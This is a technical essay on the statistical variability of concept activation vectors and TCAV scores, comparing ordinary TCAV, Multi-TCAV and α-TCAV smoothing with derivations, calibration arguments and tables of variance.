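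Wenkmann and Garreau give a similar theorem for the SVM, the default in the official TCAV code, but I would put less weight on that theorem.

The SVM minimises an average error over all the pictures. If the concept set stays fixed while the number of random pictures, N, grows, the concept pictures' share of that average falls to zero, and in the limit the SVM's direction contains no information about the concept. A few hundred random pictures are far from that limit, but an analyst who uses many thousands should give the two sets equal weight.

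The sensitivity score inherits the 1/N rate. It is the inner product of the photo's gradient with the CAV, and the gradient doesn't change between draws. A weighted sum of normally distributed entries is itself normal, so for large N the sampling noise is

τ = σ/√N

where σ is a constant that depends on the photo's gradient and on how much the activations vary.

Adding random pictures reduces only the noise that the random pictures cause. For a CAV computed as a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues write the covariance as the sum of two terms, one for each set of pictures, each divided by the size of its set. If the sets have equal spread and start with 50 pictures each, an unlimited supply of random pictures would only halve the variance, because the other half comes from the choice of concept pictures. When Wenkmann and Garreau enlarged the concept set instead, the CAVs and the sensitivities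 generally became more stable too.

### Does the 1/N law hold in real networks?

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the law on photos, census records, film reviews, and photos paired with text. At each value of N, they trained ten CAVs on separate draws of random examples and calculated the total variance across the ten, then repeated the whole procedure five or ten times. N ran from 10 to 200 for photos and from 10 to 300 for census records and reviews. They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b, in which b would be zero if the law held exactly.

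| Data and concepts | Network and layer | Logistic regression | SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: striped, zigzagged, dotted | ResNet50, layer 2 | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 7.24/N + 0.011 |
| | ResNet50, layer 3 | 5.58/N + 0.064 | 2.12/N + 0.538 | 4.13/N + 0.000 |
| Census records: male | Small income classifier, first hidden layer | 6.74/N + 0.281 | 4.63/N + 0.470 | 9.19/N + 0.105 |
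| Film reviews: positive, negative and neutral adjectives | BERT, layer 2 | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 2.69/N + 0.215 | 2.42/N + 0.000 |
| | BERT, layer 4 | 4.27/N + 0.096 | 3.02/N + 0.298 | 3.27/N + 0.000 |
| Photos with text: striped, zigzagged, dotted | CLIP, layer 4 | 6.72/N + 0.079 | – | – |
| | CLIP, layer 8 | 4.81/N + 0.073 | – | – |

The difference of means follows the 1/N law closely, except on the census records. Logistic regression follows it less well. At layer 2 of ResNet50, with 200 random pictures, the shrinking term is 0.039 and the constant is 0.100. For the SVM at the same layer, the two terms are 0.015 and 0.488, so extra pictures hardly help within this range. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret their results as agreeing with the 1/N law, but the SVM results seem to fit it poorly.

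Part of the gap may arise because the theorems describe large N and a few hundred examples are too few. The theorems also assume that the software finds the exact optimum. On the census data, changing the random starting point of the logistic regression made almost no difference, which suggests that the random examples cause most of the instability. Stronger regularisation, which penalises long CAVs, reduced this instability.

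### The coin flip at neutrality

Schnoor and colleagues model a photo's sensitivity as normally distributed, so the probability that it is positive is Φ(μ/τ). Substituting τ = σ/√N gives p = Φ(√N μ/σ). The photo counts as 1 in the TCAV score if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise, so the variance of this value is p(1 − p).

For a neutral concept, μ is zero, so p is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4 at every N. More examples narrow the bell curve around zero, but half of it still lies on each side.

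A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. If T is the score and m is its mean, then T² is never larger than T, so the variance E[T²] − m² is at most m − m², which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when m is 1/2. A neutral photo's vote therefore has the largest variance possible for a score on this scale.

Photo 4 in the earlier worked example had a sensitivity of zero until the CAV tilted by 8 degrees, which raised it to about 0.7. A tilt the other way would have lowered it to about −0.7. With a hundred times as many examples, the typical tilt might be 0.8 degrees, giving a sensitivity of about 0.07 or −0.07. The error is then ten times smaller, but the usual score counts only the sign of the sensitivity, which is just as random as before.

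A weak but nonzero effect behaves differently. The table shows the variance of a single vote for three photos. The column headings give the size of μ relative to the sampling noise at N = 50.

| N | Variance of the sensitivity, relative to N = 50 | Vote, μ = 0 | Vote, μ = 0.2τ | Vote, μ = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.133 |
| 200 | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| 800 | 1/16 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.000 |
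| 5,000 | 1/100 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.000 |

Only an exactly neutral concept has a score that stays noisy however many examples are used. For the weak effect in the fourth column, the noise goes away, but it takes 5,000 examples to reduce it to the level the stronger effect reached with 200. Halving μ quadruples the number of examples needed.

### From one photo to a whole class

A class score averages many votes, so its variance is usually far below 1/4. In the worked example, only photo 4 is borderline. If the other four votes are stable, the TCAV score alternates between 0.6 and 0.8, and its variance is 0.01.

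Every photo in the class uses the same CAV, so borderline photos don't cancel out the way independent coin flips would. Suppose 30 out of 150 zebra photos are neutral. If they flipped independently, the variance of the class score would be about 0.0003. If all 30 flip together, it is 0.01. In the extreme case, every photo has nearly the same gradient, so a neutral concept makes the entire class flip at once. The TCAV score then jumps between 0 and 1, and its variance is back at 1/4.

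Wenkmann and Garreau fitted the same kind of curve to the variance of the TCAV scores. For logistic regression at layer 2 of ResNet50, they found 0.0396/N + 0.0013. The constant corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04, which few analysts would worry about. At layer 4 of BERT, the constant was 0.023, or a standard deviation of 0.15. For the census classifier, with an SVM at the input layer, the constant for "male" was 0.081. The score would therefore keep a standard deviation of about 0.28 however many random records went into the CAV, which is enough to turn a 0.5 into a 0.8. The variance does not always plateau, however. With a difference of means at layer 4 of BERT, the fitted constant was practically zero.

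The explanation that borderline photos keep the score noisy is an intuition, not a theorem. If the underlying sensitivities in a class spread smoothly through zero, the share of photos close enough to zero to flip sign shrinks as the CAV improves, and so does the variance. The variance levels off above zero only if a sizeable group of photos has sensitivities at or very near zero.

Schnoor and colleagues' experiment on bird photos fits this more cautious reading. They tested ten attributes on ten species with a ResNet-18, using 40, 160 and 400 examples and redrawing the CAV 250 times in each setting. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N. The variance of the ordinary TCAV score also fell, but generally more slowly than that of the CAV.

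### Averaging several scores

Multi-TCAV averages the scores of s CAVs to reduce the noise. Each CAV is trained on its own batch of n examples, for a total of N = s·n. If the scores are independent and each has the same variance, the average has 1/s of that variance. Wenkmann and Garreau state this as a conjecture because it assumes that the variance of a single score doesn't depend on N. To test it, they divided 2,000 random census records into more and more batches, and the variance of the average fell.

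The price is that each batch has only n examples, so its CAV is noisier than one trained on the full budget. In Schnoor and colleagues' model, for one photo,

mean of Multi-TCAV = Φ(√n μ/σ) = Φ(√N μ/(σ√s))

variance of Multi-TCAV = p(1 − p)/s, where p is the mean above

Dividing by √s pulls the mean towards 1/2. Suppose a photo's underlying sensitivity μ equals the sampling noise (one standard error) of a CAV trained on the full budget. Ordinary TCAV then has a mean of Φ(1) = 0.84 and a variance of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13. With five batches, the mean is Φ(1/√5) = 0.67 and the variance is 0.67 × 0.33/5 = 0.04. Splitting removes two thirds of the variance and about half of the mean's distance from 1/2.

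The table gives the mean and then the variance for other cases with the same total budget.

| Batches | Neutral concept | One standard error above zero | Two standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary TCAV) | 0.50, 0.250 | 0.84, 0.133 | 0.98, 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.125 | 0.76, 0.091 | 0.92, 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.050 | 0.67, 0.044 | 0.81, 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.50, 0.013 | 0.59, 0.012 | 0.67, 0.011 |

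For a neutral concept, splitting the examples into s batches only helps, because the mean is already 1/2 and the variance falls to exactly 1/s of its former value. For the clearest effect, splitting into two or five batches increases the variance, because the pooled CAV nearly always gets the sign right, while the CAVs from the smaller batches often get it wrong, and averaging five of them doesn't fully compensate.

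Splitting the examples into batches also makes the sign less reliable. In the case with one standard error and five batches, most of the five votes are negative about 20% of the time, compared with 16% for the vote of a single CAV trained on all the examples.

### More runs or more examples?

In the lay summary of *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using many random examples to get a stable CAV, for instance to remove a bias from a network or steer its behaviour. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging over several independent runs, and they consider a modest number of random examples per run sufficient. They don't give universal numbers, because the best division between examples and runs depends on the classifier, its settings and the software. In one common software package, doubling the number of runs halved the variance and took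 about 1.5 times as long.

For the score, Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend training one CAV on every available example. They object that Multi-TCAV is underconfident, because it discards precision that the available examples could provide and gives a score closer to 1/2 than the evidence warrants. They also object that it takes more computing time, since it trains more CAVs.

Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which pictures are scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau reuse the same concept pictures in every run and divide only the random ones, which are almost unlimited. An analyst with that many random pictures need not divide anything, and can keep adding runs of the same size until the variance is negligible. The mean, however, stays at Φ(√n μ/σ), which depends on the batch size. For the photo with a redraw probability of 0.80 at 50 examples and 0.95 at 200,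 two analysts using those batch sizes would each get a very stable score, but their scores would differ. Schnoor and colleagues' model treats both kinds of picture as part of one limited supply, which makes the drawbacks of splitting harder to avoid.

Repeated runs expose instability that a single ordinary TCAV score cannot show. A lone score of 1 could reflect a strong effect or chance, whereas scores of 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0 from five runs are clearly unstable. This is a good reason to use the repeated runs that Kim and colleagues introduced, even if their average is a poor estimate of the underlying sign. Schnoor and colleagues detect the same instability from a single CAV by estimating how much it would vary between draws. Their advice to pool everything works only if the score also changes, because a pooled CAV with the usual yes-or-no vote would still leave the result to chance. They replace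 the vote with a smooth function that counts a sensitivity near zero as roughly half a vote.

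## How is the score turned into the probability that the influence is positive?

The smooth function in α-TCAV has an adjustable steepness. Schnoor and colleagues show that at one steepness, a photo's vote equals its posterior sign probability.

### Replacing the vote with a curve

The new vote is

Φ(αS)

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and α is a positive number that sets how steeply the curve rises. The table gives the vote for four sensitivities.

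| S | α = 0.1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 20 | α = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

As α approaches 0, so does αS, and every photo's vote approaches Φ(0) = 1/2 whatever its sensitivity. As α goes to infinity, αS goes to plus or minus infinity, so the vote approaches 1 for any positive sensitivity and 0 for any negative one. This limit is the ordinary TCAV vote, except that a sensitivity of zero gets 1/2 instead of 0.

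No single value of α suits every case, because S depends on the length of the CAV. Doubling the CAV's length doubles every sensitivity, and the same α then gives much more decisive votes. To choose α sensibly, we need to know how large a sensitivity must be to stand out from the sampling noise.

### A model for one photo

In symbols, Schnoor and colleagues' model of one photo's sensitivity over redraws of the CAV is

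S ~ N(μ, σ²/N)

where N is the number of examples and σ doesn't depend on N, so the sampling noise τ is σ/√N.

For a difference of means, the sensitivity is the inner product of the gradient with the concept mean, minus its inner product with the non-concept mean. Each inner product is an average of one number per picture. Averages of many independent numbers tend towards a normal distribution even if the numbers themselves are not normal, and so does the difference between two such averages. For logistic regression, the normal distribution follows from Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem. Both arguments assume large N, so with forty or fifty pictures the normal distribution is an approximation.

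### From one observed sensitivity to a probability

The model describes how S varies when μ is fixed, but the analyst has one S and wants to know about μ. Bayes' theorem makes the switch: the posterior density of μ is proportional to its prior density times the density of the observed S given μ. The second factor is

density of S given μ ∝ exp(−(S − μ)² / (2τ²))

A flat prior is the same for every μ, so it drops out and leaves only this expression. S and μ enter it only through the distance between them. Read as a function of μ, with S fixed, it is therefore another bell curve, centred on S and with the same standard deviation τ. The share of this curve that lies above zero is

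P(μ > 0 | S) = Φ(S/τ) = Φ(√N·S/σ)

For photo B, S = 0.2 and τ = 0.25, so zero lies 0.8 standard deviations below the centre of the curve. This leaves 79% of the area under the curve above zero, which gives the earlier posterior of 0.79, whereas the ordinary vote would be 1.

Comparing Φ(√N·S/σ) with Φ(αS) gives the calibrated choice of α:

α† = √N/σ = 1/τ

For photo B, α† is 1/0.25 = 4, which is why 0.79 also appears in the table of votes. One reason to use Φ instead of another S-shaped curve is that, with normal noise and a flat prior, it gives the posterior exactly, which a logistic curve could only approximate.

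The probability's calibration depends on the flat prior and on knowing τ. The prior also assigns zero probability to exact neutrality (μ = 0), so the probabilities of a positive and a negative μ add up to 1.

The calibrated α grows with the number of examples because the noise shrinks, so the same observed sensitivity becomes stronger evidence. Suppose photo B's noise of 0.25 came from 100 examples, so that σ is 2.5. With 400 examples, the noise is 0.125 and α† is 8, and an observed sensitivity of 0.2 now gives a posterior of Φ(1.6) = 0.95.

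If the analyst left α at 4 and kept adding examples, the vote would settle at Φ(4μ). For a photo with μ = 0.02, that is 0.53, even when there is no real doubt left that μ is positive. With a fixed α, the vote therefore measures the size of the influence on a scale the analyst picked. Only α† makes the vote a probability, which measures how sure we can be of the influence's sign.

### Matching Multi-TCAV instead

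Schnoor and colleagues derive another value of α, called α*, for analysts who want the average result of Multi-TCAV without training several CAVs. With s batches, this average is Φ(μ/(τ√s)), which is the earlier formula with τ in place of σ/√N. α* is the value of α for which Φ(αS) has the same average.

There is a neat way to find the average of Φ(αS). Draw a standard normal number Z independently of S. For a given S, the probability that Z falls below αS is Φ(αS). Averaged over redraws of S, this is the overall probability that Z − αS is below zero. The difference Z − αS is normal with mean −αμ and variance 1 + α²τ², so

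average of Φ(αS) = Φ(αμ / √(1 + α²τ²))

The two averages agree for every μ if

α / √(1 + α²τ²) = 1/(τ√s)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives α²τ² = 1/(s − 1), and therefore

α* = 1/(τ√(s − 1)) = √N/(σ√(s − 1))

For photo B and five batches, α* is 4/√4 = 2, so the vote is Φ(2 × 0.2) = Φ(0.4) = 0.66. The same evidence gives 1 under TCAV, 0.79 as a posterior probability, and 0.66 when matched to Multi-TCAV.

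We would also get 0.66 if the analyst had split the examples into five batches and trained a CAV on each. If the CAV trained on all the examples gives 0.2, the batch CAVs would scatter around that value, each with a standard deviation of τ√(s − 1) = 0.5. The probability that any one of them is positive is Φ(0.2/0.5), which is again 0.66. So α* is the share of positive votes we would expect from the batches, and we can compute it without training them. It also doesn't depend on how the examples happened to be divided, which is why its variance is never larger than that of Multi-TCAV under the model.

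This makes α* useful for reproducing older results, but I wouldn't read its output as a probability about the network, because it depends on how many batches the analyst chose and, in this case, the analyst never trained them. For photo B, the matched vote is 0.79 with two batches, 0.66 with five and 0.57 with twenty, although the evidence about μ is identical. α* happens to equal α† with two batches but is smaller with more than two, so those votes share Multi-TCAV's underconfidence.

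### What the scores look like over many redraws

Each of the three methods gives a photo a score that varies from redraw to redraw, and under the model each score follows a known distribution. The ordinary vote is always 0 or 1, so it has a Bernoulli distribution. Multi-TCAV divides the number of positive votes among s batches by s, so its score follows a binomial distribution rescaled to the values 0, 1/s, 2/s, ..., 1. The α-TCAV vote can take any value between 0 and 1. Its distribution is called probit-normal because applying the inverse of Φ to the vote gives a normal variable.

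Schnoor and colleagues illustrate this with a weak positive influence, μ = 0.4τ, and five batches. In 66% of redraws the ordinary vote is 1, and in the other 34% it is 0. Multi-TCAV is most often 0.6 (about 34% of redraws), followed by 0.4 (26%) and 0.8 (23%).

For α-TCAV, where the votes fall depends on how steep the curve is compared with the noise. We write α = κ/τ, where the sharpness κ has no units. The calibrated choice α† corresponds to κ = 1, and α* to κ = 1/√(s − 1), which is 0.5 for five batches. The table shows where the votes fall for the same weak influence.

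| Sharpness κ | Votes below 0.1 | Votes from 0.4 to 0.6 | Votes above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (α* with five batches) | under 1% | 36% | 2% |
| 1 (α†) | 5% | 18% | 19% |
| 4 | 24% | 5% | 53% |
| infinite (ordinary TCAV) | 34% | 0% | 66% |

When κ is below 1, the distribution has a single peak and thins out towards both ends. When κ is above 1, the votes concentrate near 0 and 1, with a dip in between. When κ is exactly 1, the density rises steadily as the vote goes from 0 to 1 if μ is positive, falls steadily if μ is negative, and is flat if μ is zero.

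This is because the density of the vote at a given value is a ratio of two bell curves. The numerator is the density of κS/τ, with standard deviation κ, and the denominator is the standard normal density, with standard deviation 1. If κ is below 1, the numerator has thinner tails than the denominator, so the ratio falls to zero at both ends. If κ is above 1, it has thicker tails and the ratio rises at both ends. At κ = 1 the curves have the same width, so only a difference between their centres can tilt the ratio towards one end.

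Schnoor and colleagues describe α† as the most confident score just before the distribution splits in two. I don't think this is a separate argument for α†, because the distribution changes shape where αS has a standard deviation of 1, and α† is defined as the value of α that makes the standard deviation 1.

The flat distribution at μ = 0 means that a neutral photo's posterior sign probability is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. It exceeds 0.95 in 5% of redraws and falls below 0.05 in another 5%. More examples do not help, because α† grows as fast as the noise shrinks. The variance stays at 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the ordinary vote, so calibrated smoothing reduces the randomness at neutrality but does not remove it. With a fixed α, the vote would settle at 1/2 as examples are added, but it would no longer be a posterior probability.

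### From one photo to a class

So far the photo has been fixed. A class contains many photos, and it is tempting to estimate one noise level for all of them and use a single α. This goes wrong because photos have different gradients, and a longer gradient amplifies the errors in the CAV. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the CAV, which records how its entries vary and covary between redraws, then a photo with gradient g has sampling noise

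τ = √(gᵀΣg)

In the first worked example, the layer had two outputs. Suppose redrawing the examples makes the two entries of the CAV vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in the sensitivity is then 0.1 times the length of the gradient. This noise is 0.5 for photo 4, with gradient (4, −3), and about 0.06 for photo 3, with gradient (0.5, −0.25). A sensitivity of 0.1 would therefore be very weak evidence of a positive influence for photo 4, but quite strong evidence for photo 3.

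Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each photo's sensitivity by its own noise before smoothing:

t = S/τ

class score = average of Φ(κt) over the photos

The covariance Σ is the same for every photo, so the analyst estimates it once. Setting κ = 1 averages the posterior sign probabilities, κ = 1/√(s − 1) matches Multi-TCAV, and letting κ go to infinity recovers TCAV. If a photo's gradient is zero, t is undefined and the photo gets 1/2. Multiplying the CAV by a fixed positive number scales S and τ equally and leaves t unchanged. FastCAV and PatternCAV vectors computed from the same examples differ only by such a factor, so they give identical class scores.

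Here are photo B and two other hypothetical photos, with five batches for the match.

| Photo | S | τ | t | TCAV vote | Posterior (κ = 1) | Multi-TCAV match (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| E | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| **Class score** | | | | **1.00** | **0.82** | **0.70** |

Photo E has by far the largest sensitivity but the least certain sign, while photo F has the smallest sensitivity and the most certain sign. Using the spread of the three sensitivities, about 0.49, as a common noise level would reverse this order of certainty, giving probabilities of 0.66 for B, 0.98 for E and 0.58 for F. The spread includes real differences between photos as well as errors in the CAV. Those differences would remain even with a perfect CAV, so dividing by the spread would still make the signs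 look uncertain when they were known exactly.

### Reading the class average

A class score of 0.82 means we should expect about 2.5 of these three photos to have a positive underlying sensitivity, not that there is a 0.82 probability that all three do.

The probability that all three are positive depends on how the photos' errors are related. If the errors were independent, we could multiply the three posteriors and get 0.53. But the photos share one CAV, so their errors can be correlated. If they were as correlated as possible, the probability would be 0.69, the posterior for the least certain photo. The average is 0.82 in either case, because expected counts add up whether or not the errors are related. So we can report the average without knowing how the errors are related, but it doesn't show how much the true share might differ from 0.82.

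Because each sensitivity is divided by its own noise, the class average reflects only how large the sensitivities are relative to their noise, not how strongly the concept acts. Schnoor and colleagues present smoothing as a way to take a sensitivity's magnitude into account, which it does when α is fixed.

In the first worked example, with the noise assumed above, photos 1 and 2 have posteriors of almost exactly 1, photo 3 has 0.96, photo 4 has 0.5 and photo 5 has 0.04, for a class score of 0.70. Making photo 5's gradient a hundred times as long, as before, changes its sensitivity from −0.2 to −20. Its noise also grows a hundredfold, so its t and the class score stay the same. An analyst who cares about the strength of the influence therefore has to report the sensitivities as well.

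## In what sense is that probability optimal?

The best score depends on how we count errors. Schnoor and colleagues call the posterior sign probability Bayes-optimal under squared error, meaning no other score has a smaller expected squared error if their model and the flat prior are right. If we count only wrong signs, the ordinary yes-or-no vote is already optimal.

### Squared error and the Brier score

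We can treat a photo's score q as a forecast that its underlying sensitivity μ is positive. Let θ be 1 if μ is positive and 0 if it isn't. The squared error (q − θ)² is the forecast's Brier score. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their squared errors. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 1/2 scores 0.25.

Suppose the posterior probability that μ is positive is p. The expected Brier score of reporting q is then

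p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only if q equals p, so the best report is the posterior probability. For Photo B, reporting the posterior of 0.79 gives an expected Brier score of 0.167. Reporting 0.66, the value matched to five-batch Multi-TCAV, gives 0.185, and reporting 1, as ordinary TCAV does, gives 0.212.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The absolute error |q − θ| is not strictly proper. Its expected value, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, falls as q rises whenever p is above 1/2, so a forecaster who thought an event 60% likely would minimize it by reporting 100%.

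The Brier score also distinguishes useful calibrated forecasts from useless ones. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21. A calibrated colleague who says 60% on half the days and 0% on the other half scores 0.12.

For a whole class, the natural quantity to estimate is the share of photos whose underlying sensitivity is positive. The posterior mean of that share minimizes expected squared error, and it equals the average of the photos' posterior probabilities of positive sensitivity.

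### When only the sign matters

Under 0–1 loss, the analyst must declare the influence positive or negative, and a wrong declaration incurs a loss of 1. The expected loss is 1 − p for declaring it positive and p for declaring it negative, so "positive" is the best choice if p is above 1/2. With a flat prior, p is above 1/2 exactly when S is above zero, so the best declaration is the ordinary TCAV vote.

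An analyst who only needs the more probable sign therefore gains nothing from smoothing. But the vote discards how probable that sign is, which matters when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly declaring a positive influence is four times as bad as wrongly declaring a negative one. "Positive" is then the better choice only if p is above 0.8. Photo B is just below this threshold and photo F, at 0.98, is well above it, although both have an ordinary vote of 1.

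### No sharpness is best for every influence

A Bayes-optimal probability has the smallest average error over the possible values of μ. For one photo, μ has a single value, and the sharpness κ that gives the smallest error depends on that value.

For a photo with a positive μ, the right answer is 1. The mean squared error of the photo's score over redraws of the CAV is the squared bias plus the variance, where the bias is the average score minus 1.

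- As κ approaches 0, the score is always 1/2. Its variance is zero and its bias is −1/2, so the squared error is 1/4 however strong the influence.
- As κ goes to infinity, the score becomes the ordinary vote. Its bias is Φ(μ/τ) − 1 and its variance is Φ(μ/τ)(1 − Φ(μ/τ)). The squared bias and the variance add up to 1 − Φ(μ/τ), the probability of getting the sign wrong.

The table gives the mean squared error under the normal model for three strengths of influence. For μ = τ, the ordinary vote has a squared bias of 0.025 and a variance of 0.133, for a mean squared error of 0.159. The calibrated score, with κ = 1, has a larger squared bias, 0.057, but a much smaller variance, 0.056.

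| Underlying sensitivity | κ → 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ → ∞ (ordinary TCAV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.4τ | 0.250 | **0.215** | 0.229 | 0.264 | 0.345 |
| μ = τ | 0.250 | 0.134 | **0.113** | 0.118 | 0.159 |
| μ = 2τ | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.023 | **0.017** | 0.023 |

Of these five settings, the flattest curve that still responds to the data has the lowest error for the weak influence, and a steep one has the lowest error for the strong influence. The analyst can't tell which setting is best without knowing μ. If we add up the errors over all values of μ with equal weight, as the flat prior does, the total is 0.56τ for κ = 1, 0.61τ for κ = 2, 0.66τ for κ = 0.5 and 0.80τ for the ordinary vote. The calibrated score (κ = 1) therefore has a total error about 29% lower than the ordinary vote's, although its error is slightly higher at μ = 2τ.

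Low variance alone does not make a measure good. In the first version of their paper, Schnoor and colleagues tested texture concepts on the image network ResNet-50 and included a deliberately gentle curve. Its scores had 8 to 13% of the variance of Multi-TCAV's, but their average moved towards 1/2.

Another criterion, admissibility, needs no prior. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator does at least as well for every μ and better for some. Hwang and Pemantle (1996) studied the p-value as an estimate of whether a hypothesis is true, and found that, under certain conditions, it is admissible for one-sided tests and inadmissible for two-sided ones. Their result covers a wide class of proper loss functions and carries over to the posterior sign probability, which under a flat prior is one minus a one-sided p-value. Admissibility is a weak requirement, though, since a constant score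 of 1/2 also meets it under squared error. Any score that varies has an error above 1/4 for some μ very close to zero.

### The same average as Multi-TCAV, with less variance

The matched score, with κ = 1/√(s − 1), has the same mean as Multi-TCAV by construction. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is never larger than Multi-TCAV's, whatever the value of μ.

Let S₁, ..., S_s be one photo's sensitivities along the CAVs from s equal batches. If each CAV is a difference of means, the pooled CAV is the average of the batch CAVs, so the pooled sensitivity S is the average of S₁, ..., S_s. S has variance τ², and each S_j has variance sτ² because each batch has 1/s of the examples.

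1. S_j contributes to S with a weight of 1/s and is independent of the other batches. The covariance of S_j and S is therefore sτ²/s = τ², the same as the variance of S.
2. It follows that the difference S_j − S has zero covariance with S. For jointly normal variables, this means that S_j − S is independent of S.
3. The variance of S_j − S is sτ² − 2τ² + τ² = (s − 1)τ².
4. Once we know S, batch j votes "positive" if S_j − S is greater than −S. The probability of this is Φ(S/(τ√(s − 1))), which is the matched score.
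5. Multi-TCAV is the average of s such votes, so its expected value given S is also the matched score.

The law of total variance then gives

variance of Multi-TCAV = variance of the matched score + average variance of Multi-TCAV given S

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the claim. It measures the noise that comes only from which examples landed in which batch. This kind of improvement is called Rao–Blackwellisation, which means replacing an estimator with its expected value given a summary that holds all the information about the unknown. The analyst can compute the improved score because the unknown μ doesn't appear in step 4.

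For a class, the argument has to condition on the whole pooled CAV, because the photos' errors are related and a smaller variance for each photo would not by itself imply a smaller variance for their average. The steps are otherwise the same. The difference between a batch CAV and the pooled CAV is independent of the pooled CAV, and the expected class score from Multi-TCAV, given the pooled CAV, is the average of the photos' matched scores. This result requires using each photo's own sampling noise to compute its matched score. It also requires the batch CAVs to be normally distributed and to average to the pooled CAV, which is only approximately true for logistic regression.

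#### How much variance does the match remove?

For a neutral photo, there is an exact formula. Draw two standard normal numbers independently of t, the photo's standardised sensitivity. The average of Φ(κt)² is the probability that both numbers fall below κt. The two differences, each number minus κt, have a correlation of κ²/(1 + κ²), which equals 1/s at the matched sharpness. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both negative with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Subtracting the squared mean, 1/4, leaves a variance of arcsin(1/s)/(2π). Multi-TCAV has a variance of 1/(4s), so

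variance ratio = (2/π) × s × arcsin(1/s)

The ratio is 0.67 for two batches and 0.64 for five, and it approaches 2/π, also about 0.64, as the number of batches grows. The match therefore removes a third of the variance, or slightly more, at neutrality and a larger share away from it, as the figures for five batches show.

| Underlying sensitivity | Mean of both scores | Variance of Multi-TCAV | Variance of the matched score | Ratio |
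|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| τ | 0.67 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.61 |
| 2τ | 0.81 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.51 |

The first version of the α-TCAV paper claimed a larger reduction in variance. It used a logistic curve and an approximate variance formula, which gave a variance ratio that fell from about 0.55 for two batches to 0.46 for many, regardless of μ. At neutrality with two batches, the approximation gives a variance of 0.069, while the exact value for the normal curve is 0.083. A reduction of about half is realistic when the influence is clear, but not for the borderline photos whose noise prompted the change.

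The match also saves time. In the ResNet-50 experiments, one smoothed score took about 2 seconds, and Multi-TCAV with fifty batches took about 11.

The calibrated score responds more strongly to real influences than Multi-TCAV does, but it is no less noisy. At neutrality, the score with κ = 1 has a variance of 1/12, the same as Multi-TCAV with three batches, and Multi-TCAV with more batches has a lower variance.

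### What smoothing leaves at neutrality

A neutral photo's calibrated score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however many examples are used. A p-value has the same distribution when the true parameter value lies on the boundary of the null hypothesis.

An analyst who tests 200 neutral concepts on one photo should therefore expect ten scores above 0.95 and ten below 0.05. Collecting more examples changes which concepts get these scores, but not the expected number.

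A class average helps only if the photos respond differently to errors in the CAV. If every photo has nearly the same gradient, the class score is itself almost uniformly distributed. If half the photos have the opposite gradient to the other half, a low score offsets each high one, and the class score is 1/2 in every redraw.

The scores can be calibrated despite these false alarms, because calibration concerns all the cases given a certain score, averaged over the prior, and a flat prior assigns exact neutrality a probability of zero. If neutral or nearly neutral concepts are common, the prior is wrong and the scores are miscalibrated.

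### How confident is the flat prior?

A flat prior tends to push the score toward more confidence in the observed sign. *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (Casella and Berger, 1987) compares the one-sided p-value with the posterior probability that μ is zero or negative, under all priors that are symmetric about zero and have a single peak there. For a positive observation with normal noise, the lower limit of that posterior probability equals the p-value, and the posterior probability approaches this limit as the prior becomes flatter.

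The theorem also implies that when S is positive, the calibrated score Φ(S/τ) is the highest probability of a positive μ that any symmetric, single-peaked prior can justify. Pratt objected in a published comment on their paper that a small lower bound is of little use, because the posterior may be far from it. The objection applies here too, since an upper bound of 0.98 doesn't show that a realistic prior would give 0.98, or even 0.8.

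If the prior has more than one peak, the calibrated score can be too cautious. Suppose every photo had an underlying sensitivity of either 2τ or −2τ, with equal prior probability. Photo E, which has a standardised sensitivity of 0.5, would then have a 0.88 probability of a positive influence, compared with its calibrated score of 0.69. This would be a strange prior for concepts because it rules out weak influences. Heavy-tailed noise also breaks the equality. With Cauchy noise, an observation of 2 has a p-value of 0.148, but Casella and Berger found a flat prior of limited width that lowers the posterior to 0.119.

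A prior that allows exact neutrality makes a much larger difference. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, gave half the prior probability to an effect of exactly zero and found that p-values then greatly overstate the evidence against a zero effect. Suppose that half of the photos are neutral and that the rest have underlying sensitivities drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3τ. A photo with a calibrated score of 0.95 then has only a 0.49 probability of a positive influence, with a 0.48 probability of none and a 0.03 probability of a negative one.

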